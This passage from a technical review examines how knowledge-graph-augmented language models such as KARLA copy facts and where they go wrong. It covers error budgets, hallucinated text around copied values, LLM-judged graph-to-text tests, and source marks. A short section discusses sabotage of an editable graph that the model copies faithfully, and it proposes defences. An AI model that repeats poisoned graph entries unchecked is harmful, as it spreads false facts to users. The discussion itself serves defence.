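When the graph holds several values, such as Elvis Presley's awards, KARLA picks one at random. This works as long as nothing else in the sentence narrows the choice. If the sentence has already given a year and only one of five awards fits that year, KARLA picks the right one 20% of the time.

This may also explain the Arabic demonym. Wikidata lists the names for a country's people in many languages under one relation, so a random choice among them will seldom produce the English word. Former leaders and employers cause a similar problem if the graph keeps them without dates.

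LMLMs sometimes store a list as one value, so the model has to write out the whole list or select from it. For facts tied to a date, the simplest solution would be to include the date in the query, but KARLA's queries contain only a subject and a relation.

### Deliberately false entries

The Counterfactual YAGO results also suggest how KARLA would respond to sabotage. KARLA follows 96.1% of changes to the graph, and it would presumably follow malicious changes just as well, because nothing in its design distinguishes them from corrections. The model with facts in its prompt followed the altered graph only 77.8% of the time for popular entities, so its memory would override some false entries about well-known subjects, but also some genuine corrections.

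A graph that anyone can edit is a risky source for a model that copies faithfully. Using a fixed, reviewed version of the graph or delaying recent changes could reduce the risk, but either would make the facts older. A system could also compare each copied value with the model's own prediction and ask a person to check large differences. DataGemma already shows the reader both figures, and the same approach could work for names and dates.

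Extra entries seem to do less harm when the right one is present. In Raeesi and Roed's databases, adding reworded facts with the same values left accuracy before deletion at about 33%. Adding similar facts with different values didn't lower it either. But the databases had only 100 to 240 facts each, and the added facts weren't designed to be retrieved instead of the right one.

### Errors in linking names

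A correct graph doesn't help if the system looks up the wrong entity. The sentence-completion test of the Knowledge Graph Language Model gives a rough measure of this problem. When the system linked entities automatically instead of being given the correct ones, its accuracy fell from 94% to 85% for birthplaces, from 65% to 61% for birth dates, and from 61% to 25% for book authors.

That linker is old, and newer ones should do better. KARLA's PopQA scores don't show how much better, because the questions used full Wikipedia titles instead of ambiguous names.

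### An error budget

All these errors multiply. For a copied value to be right, the system has to link the name to the correct entity, choose the right relation, find a value in the graph, and find that the value is true:

P(right) = P(link) · P(relation) · P(coverage) · P(true value)

KARLA's results help with a rough estimate of coverage. On Counterfactual YAGO, an answer is right if it matches the graph, so missing and false entries hardly matter, and the version with 4 billion weights scored 96.1%. On PopQA it scored 80.9%, and with an empty graph 24.7%. Suppose YAGO had a usable answer for a share s of the PopQA questions, and KARLA got 96.1% of those right and 24.7% of the rest. Then

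0.961 · s + 0.247 · (1 − s) = 0.809

which gives s = 0.79. This assumes that the two tests are otherwise equally difficult. It is probably generous for other subjects, because PopQA's questions come from Wikidata, which is also YAGO's main source.

For an illustration, let coverage be 0.80 and the chance of choosing the right relation 0.90, in line with KARLA's accuracy on YAGO paragraphs. The other two numbers are guesses: 0.95 for linking and 0.97 for a true value. The product is

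0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.97 = 0.66

The four steps each work at least 80% of the time, but together they produce a correct value only about 66% of the time. Of every 100 facts, the system links 5 to the wrong entity, chooses the wrong relation for 9.5, finds no value for 17.1 and copies a false value for about 2. If a tenth of the queries also involve three values, only one of which fits, the share of correct values falls from 66% to 62%.

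The next table compares the three responses to a missing fact, assuming for simplicity that a wrong entity or relation always leads to a wrong value.

| Response to a missing fact | Right | Wrong | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy another fact | 66% | 34% | 0% |
| Use memory that is right 25% of the time | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| Use memory that is right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Leave the fact out | 66% | 17% | 17% |

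A model makes half as many errors when it leaves the fact out as when it copies another one. The largest remaining source of error is choosing the wrong relation, so better queries would prevent more errors than correcting the few false values.

Multiplying rates from separate tests assumes that the steps fail independently, and they probably don't. An obscure entity is likely to be harder to link and less well covered. Suppose half the facts are about popular entities, with rates of 0.99 for linking and 0.98 for coverage, and half are about obscure ones, with rates of 0.91 and 0.62. The averages are the same as before, and the overall result hardly changes, at 67%. But the system gets 85% right for popular entities and only 49% for obscure ones, the ones a model most needs to look up.

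## False statements around correctly copied facts

A copied value can be right while the sentence around it is false, because the model generates the other words from its own vocabulary. The error may be a wrong relation between two correct names, or an extra claim that no triple supports.

### A 1986 game for the PlayStation 3

Hayashi and colleagues published a sample that their Latent Relation Language Model wrote about the 1991 video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. They had drawn ten samples and chose the one with the lowest perplexity. The model copies each name as a unit, and all eight copied phrases in the sample match the triples it had. The text is still mostly wrong:

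| Statement about the game | Source | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Sonic Team developed it | Copied | Yes |
| Sega published it | Copied | Yes |
| It runs on the PlayStation 3 and Xbox 360 | Copied | Yes |
| It runs on the Wii | Vocabulary | Yes |
| It dates from 1986 | Vocabulary | No, 1991 |
| It is a role-playing game | Vocabulary | No, a platform game |
| Sony Computer Entertainment published it | Vocabulary | No, Sega |

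The sample names Sony as the publisher and then puts the copied "SEGA" in brackets, as if they were the same company. It also gives *Sonic the Hedgehog 2*, the game's sequel, as another name for the game. The word "Sonic" in that title was correctly copied from the "series" relation.

The triples printed with the sample include no genre or release date, so the model couldn't have copied either, although the title in its prompt did contain "1991". It could have copied the publisher at the first opportunity, but it generated words from its vocabulary instead and copied the publisher a moment later. Nothing in the design checks words generated from the vocabulary against the graph.

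Ahn and colleagues' 2016 model made a similar mistake about Louise Allbritton, calling her "he" although her gender was among the facts it had. String matching can find "Oklahoma" in a sentence but can't match "female" with "she", so the training labels would have treated pronouns as ordinary words. When the model selects "not a fact", the gender fact doesn't directly influence the next word, which then depends on which words usually occur together in the training text. The model had also just copied "Actor", because Freebase had no entry for "actress", and that probably made "he" more likely.

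### Contradicting the graph and going beyond it

A survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), *Large Language Models Hallucination*, distinguishes two kinds of unsupported statement. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something the source doesn't contain. If the source says only that Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the answer "Charles Dickens" is an intrinsic hallucination. An answer that correctly names Austen and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797 contains an extrinsic one. Alansari and Luqman note that such additions can be true.

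In the Sonic sample, "role-playing" is false, but the graph doesn't cover it. "Sony" contradicts the triple that gives Sega as the publisher, but only if the graph lists every publisher, since some games have two. A date of birth is easier to check because a person has only one.

A program that has only the graph can report that an added statement lacks support in the graph, but it can't determine whether the statement is true. Deleting every addition would remove true statements along with false ones.

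### Putting a given set of facts into words

Graph-to-text generation is the cleanest test of the writing itself. The model receives a few triples and has to express all of them and nothing else. It doesn't have to link names, choose queries or handle missing facts, so any mistake must come from putting the triples into words.

In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) compared six models on this task. They fine-tuned T5-large and the newer T5-Gemma2. They prompted the other four (GPT-5 mini, Gemma 4 31B, Granite 4.2 30B and Nemotron 3 Ultra) with instructions and three similar examples, and turned their reasoning modes off or set them to minimal.

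With a one-line prompt, GPT-5 mini turned a triple about a footballer's club into "Abel Hernandez is a club for the Uruguay national football team". A longer prompt removed such errors.

The test sets were two versions of WebNLG, which pairs small graphs with short descriptions, and DART, which adds facts from Wikipedia tables and other sources. Priyanka and colleagues chose them because the descriptions stay close to the triples. In another dataset, TEKGEN, the average text mentions 0.84 entities and 0.92 relations that aren't in its graph, so a model trained on it would learn to add information that isn't in the graph.

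Two further models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, acted as judges and answered three questions about each text:

1. Does the graph support every fact in the text?
2. Does the text reproduce all names, values and numbers correctly?
3. Does it express all relations correctly, without reversing or contradicting them?

They also checked for each triple whether the text described it.

The judges' instructions included an example of a failure for each question. In the first, the graph gives the United States as the country of the novel *A Loyal Character Dancer*, and the text describes the book as "published in English". No triple gives the language, so the text fails the first question. The novel is in English, but the same guess would be wrong for a Spanish-language novel published in the United States. The second example changes the title to "The Loyal Character Dancers". The third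 reverses the relation between a novel and its author, stating that *A Severed Wasp* is the author of Madeleine L'Engle.

The table gives the results for the 2017 version of WebNLG, which has 1,862 test graphs. In each cell, the first percentage comes from DeepSeek and the second from GLM. The last column gives the percentage of all triples that the texts left out, and the other columns give percentages of texts.

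| Model | Any of the three errors | Wrong relation | Distorted name or value | Unsupported fact | Omitted triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 17.5 / 12.1 | 10.5 / 6.8 | 13.4 / 7.8 | 12.5 / 7.8 | 4.4 / 3.5 |
| T5-Gemma2 | 23.2 / 16.4 | 13.0 / 8.8 | 19.4 / 12.9 | 15.4 / 11.2 | 4.6 / 3.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.2 / 3.4 | 2.9 / 1.1 | 6.6 / 1.8 | 3.7 / 2.2 | 0.8 / 0.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 4.5 / 2.4 | 2.3 / 1.2 | 2.7 / 1.0 | 3.0 / 1.5 | 0.8 / 0.4 |
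| Granite 4.2 | 9.7 / 5.3 | 4.4 / 2.5 | 6.5 / 2.5 | 6.3 / 4.2 | 1.1 / 0.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 8.5 / 3.5 | 3.6 / 1.2 | 5.8 / 1.7 | 4.9 / 2.3 | 0.9 / 0.4 |

Both judges found far fewer errors in the texts of the four prompted models, and the pattern was the same on the other two datasets. Errors became more common as the graphs grew. By DeepSeek's count, T5-large failed at least one question in 8% of texts for graphs with one or two triples and in 26% for graphs with four or more. GPT-5 mini's rate rose from 4% to 12%. An encyclopedia article or a report would need to express many more facts than these graphs contain.

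### Additions that the judges missed

One of the researchers also checked the texts that T5-large and Nemotron wrote for 110 of the graphs, and another settled the disputed cases. By their standard, 14 of T5-large's texts and 9 of Nemotron's contained an unsupported or wrong statement, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The two models made different kinds of error. Of T5-large's 14 texts with errors, ten had distorted names or wrong relations and three had unsupported additions. The paper doesn't account for the remaining text. All nine of Nemotron's errors were unsupported additions. DeepSeek detected all ten of the distortions and wrong relations, and GLM detected eight, but the judges flagged only one of the twelve additions.

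The judges' low rates for the prompted models therefore show mainly that these models seldom garble names or reverse relations. DeepSeek's 8.5% for Nemotron is close to the human figure of 8.2% only by coincidence. DeepSeek flagged six Nemotron texts in the sample, and only one of them was among the nine that the researchers had marked as wrong. The human figure is also uncertain, since nine wrong texts out of 110 are compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 15%.

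On the full dataset, the judges caught some additions that strengthened a relation, such as "language" becoming "official language" and "largest city" becoming "county seat". A copying mechanism would not prevent these errors, because the name can be copied correctly in either version. Copying prevents distorted names, but Nemotron had none in the sample, so copying would not have corrected any of its nine faulty texts.

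### Why word overlap is misleading

Researchers have usually scored graph-to-text models by comparing their texts with human-written ones. The best-known score, BLEU, is based on the share of a text's one- to four-word sequences that also occur in a reference text. T5-large had the highest BLEU score on WebNLG 2017, at 58.6, while the four prompted models scored between 51.9 and 55.5. But both judges found more errors in T5-large's texts than in any prompted model's.

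An invented comparison shows how this can happen. Let the reference be "A Severed Wasp was written by Madeleine L'Engle".

| Text | Words also in the reference | Pairs of neighbouring words also in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Madeleine L'Engle was written by A Severed Wasp | 8 of 8 | 5 of 7 |
| Madeleine L'Engle is the author of A Severed Wasp | 5 of 9 | 3 of 8 |

The false sentence scores higher on both counts because it reuses the wording of the reference. Fine-tuned models have learned this wording from thousands of similar descriptions, which probably accounts for much of their advantage in BLEU.

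Across texts, the reference-based scores correlated only weakly (0.06 to 0.36) with DeepSeek's answers to the three questions, partly because most texts had no errors and partly because DeepSeek missed additions. The low correlation therefore doesn't mean that DeepSeek was right whenever it disagreed with the scores.

### Conversations based on a graph

A model in a conversation has more freedom to add things because it also chooses what to talk about. In *Neural Path Hunter*, Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) studied this with GPT-2 and OpenDialKG, a collection of conversations whose replies come with relevant triples. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write a reply from the conversation and the triples, and people judged 1,500 replies.

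When GPT-2 always picked the most probable word, 21% of its replies contained a hallucination. When it picked at random from the 20 most probable words, 40% did. Most of these hallucinations were extrinsic by Dziri and colleagues' definition, which is broader than Alansari and Luqman's. Under the broader definition, an intrinsic hallucination wrongly connects entities in the nearby part of the graph, and an extrinsic one brings in something from outside that part. Sony would therefore be extrinsic in the Sonic sample, even though it contradicts the publisher triple.

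Such additions are common in the training data. In OpenDialKG, 54.8% of the human replies mention entities that appear neither in the conversation nor in the triples around its topic. People who talk about films draw on what they know, and much of what they added was presumably true. But a model that imitates them learns to add names whether or not it has the facts to support them.

Dziri and colleagues tried to repair the replies after the model had written them. A program called a critic flags suspicious names, and a second program replaces each one with an entity from the nearby part of the graph. In a conversation about Roald Dahl, GPT-2 credited him with *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*, which are by H. G. Wells. The second program replaced these with *The BFG* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, which Dahl did write.

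To test the repair, people judged 200 replies that the critic had flagged. Before the repair, 97.5% of them contained a hallucination. Afterwards, 56.5% still did, even though every replacement name came from the graph. Results for two other dialogue models were similar.

There are several likely reasons. The second program can pick the wrong entity, and because it changes only names, it can't correct a false relation between entities. The critic also misses errors, and in a separate test it found 61% of the hallucinated words that people had marked. Its training used human replies as examples of text without hallucinations, even though more than half of them mention outside entities. It later flagged only 5.2% of human replies, so it had probably learned to accept many additions.

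The models of 2026 are much better at reproducing names and relations from a graph. But additions were the most common problem in GPT-2's replies, and they were the only kind of error Nemotron made.

### The text between the copied values

In the paragraphs used to test KARLA, 22% of the tokens come from the graph when it is YAGO, and 13% when it is the biomedical graph PrimeKG. Crespin and colleagues conclude that a similar share of the generated text is based on explicit triples. But GPT-5 mini wrote these paragraphs, and the share may be different in text that KARLA writes freely.

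Much of the rest consists of the subject's name and harmless words such as "was born in". These words still matter, since they express the relation, and "died in" before the same copied place would make a different claim. Other parts state facts of their own. In the published example about Giuseppe Tornatore, 14 of the 56 words are marked values: two occupations, a date, a birthplace and an award. The other words include at least six further claims:

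- Tornatore is Italian.
- Bagheria is a small town in Sicily.
- He did early work in documentary television.
- He became internationally prominent.
- His storytelling is nostalgic.
- He won the award for *Cinema Paradiso*.

If each of these had an independent 90% chance of being right, all six would be right only 53% of the time, even with every marked value correct.

The published PrimeKG example also adds claims, although its instructions forbid this. In the triples, the drug acetazolamide targets the protein carbonic anhydrase 2 and is indicated for glaucoma. The paragraph adds that the drug inhibits the protein and that reducing fluid production in the eye lowers the pressure there. Both additions are correct.

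More than 40% of the claims in KARLA's biographies lacked support. FActScore doesn't distinguish copied values from the text around them, so it is unclear how many unsupported claims came from each. Crespin and colleagues could find out by scoring claims that contain a copied value separately from the rest.

### Marking the copied spans

A system that copies values can show readers where each one came from. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, using statistics from basketball games instead of a knowledge graph. Their language model writes the name of a field, such as the visiting team's city, and a program replaces it with the stored value. The value is highlighted, and readers can hover over it to see which field it came from.

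In summaries of 20 games, more than 99% of the references pointed to the right field. A program that instead searched the finished text for matching values found the right field only 35% to 46% of the time, because many players have the same number of points or rebounds.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues then asked 60 people to check summaries against the statistics. Each person saw two summaries with marks and two without. The researchers created errors by replacing one reference with another whose value differed by no more than 2. People found the errors equally often with and without marks, but with marks they took 20% less time, rated the task 14% easier, and were 5% more confident in their answers.

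Marks made checking faster but no more accurate, so the increase in people's confidence is a slight concern. The increase may simply reflect how much easier it was to find the right number in the table.

All the planted errors were in values that the marked version highlighted, so the study can't show whether readers overlook errors elsewhere. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the text around a correct reference can still be wrong. A reader who checked only the copied names in the Sonic sample would find that all eight matched the graph and would miss the wrong year, genre and publisher.

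Marks might make the rest of a text seem more reliable than it is, since a page with many verified values looks carefully checked. Or they might make readers more cautious by showing that the unmarked parts have no source. To find out, researchers could plant errors in the unmarked text and compare how often people notice them with and without marks nearby. It would also be useful to tell half the readers that the unmarked text comes from the model.

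A mark showing only that "Oklahoma" came from the graph makes the sentence about Louise Allbritton's death look reliable, while a mark showing the whole triple lets the reader see "place of birth" beside "died in" and spot the mistake. For claims without any copied value, such as Sonic's genre, a system would need to check the graph or another source separately and visibly label any claim for which it finds no support.
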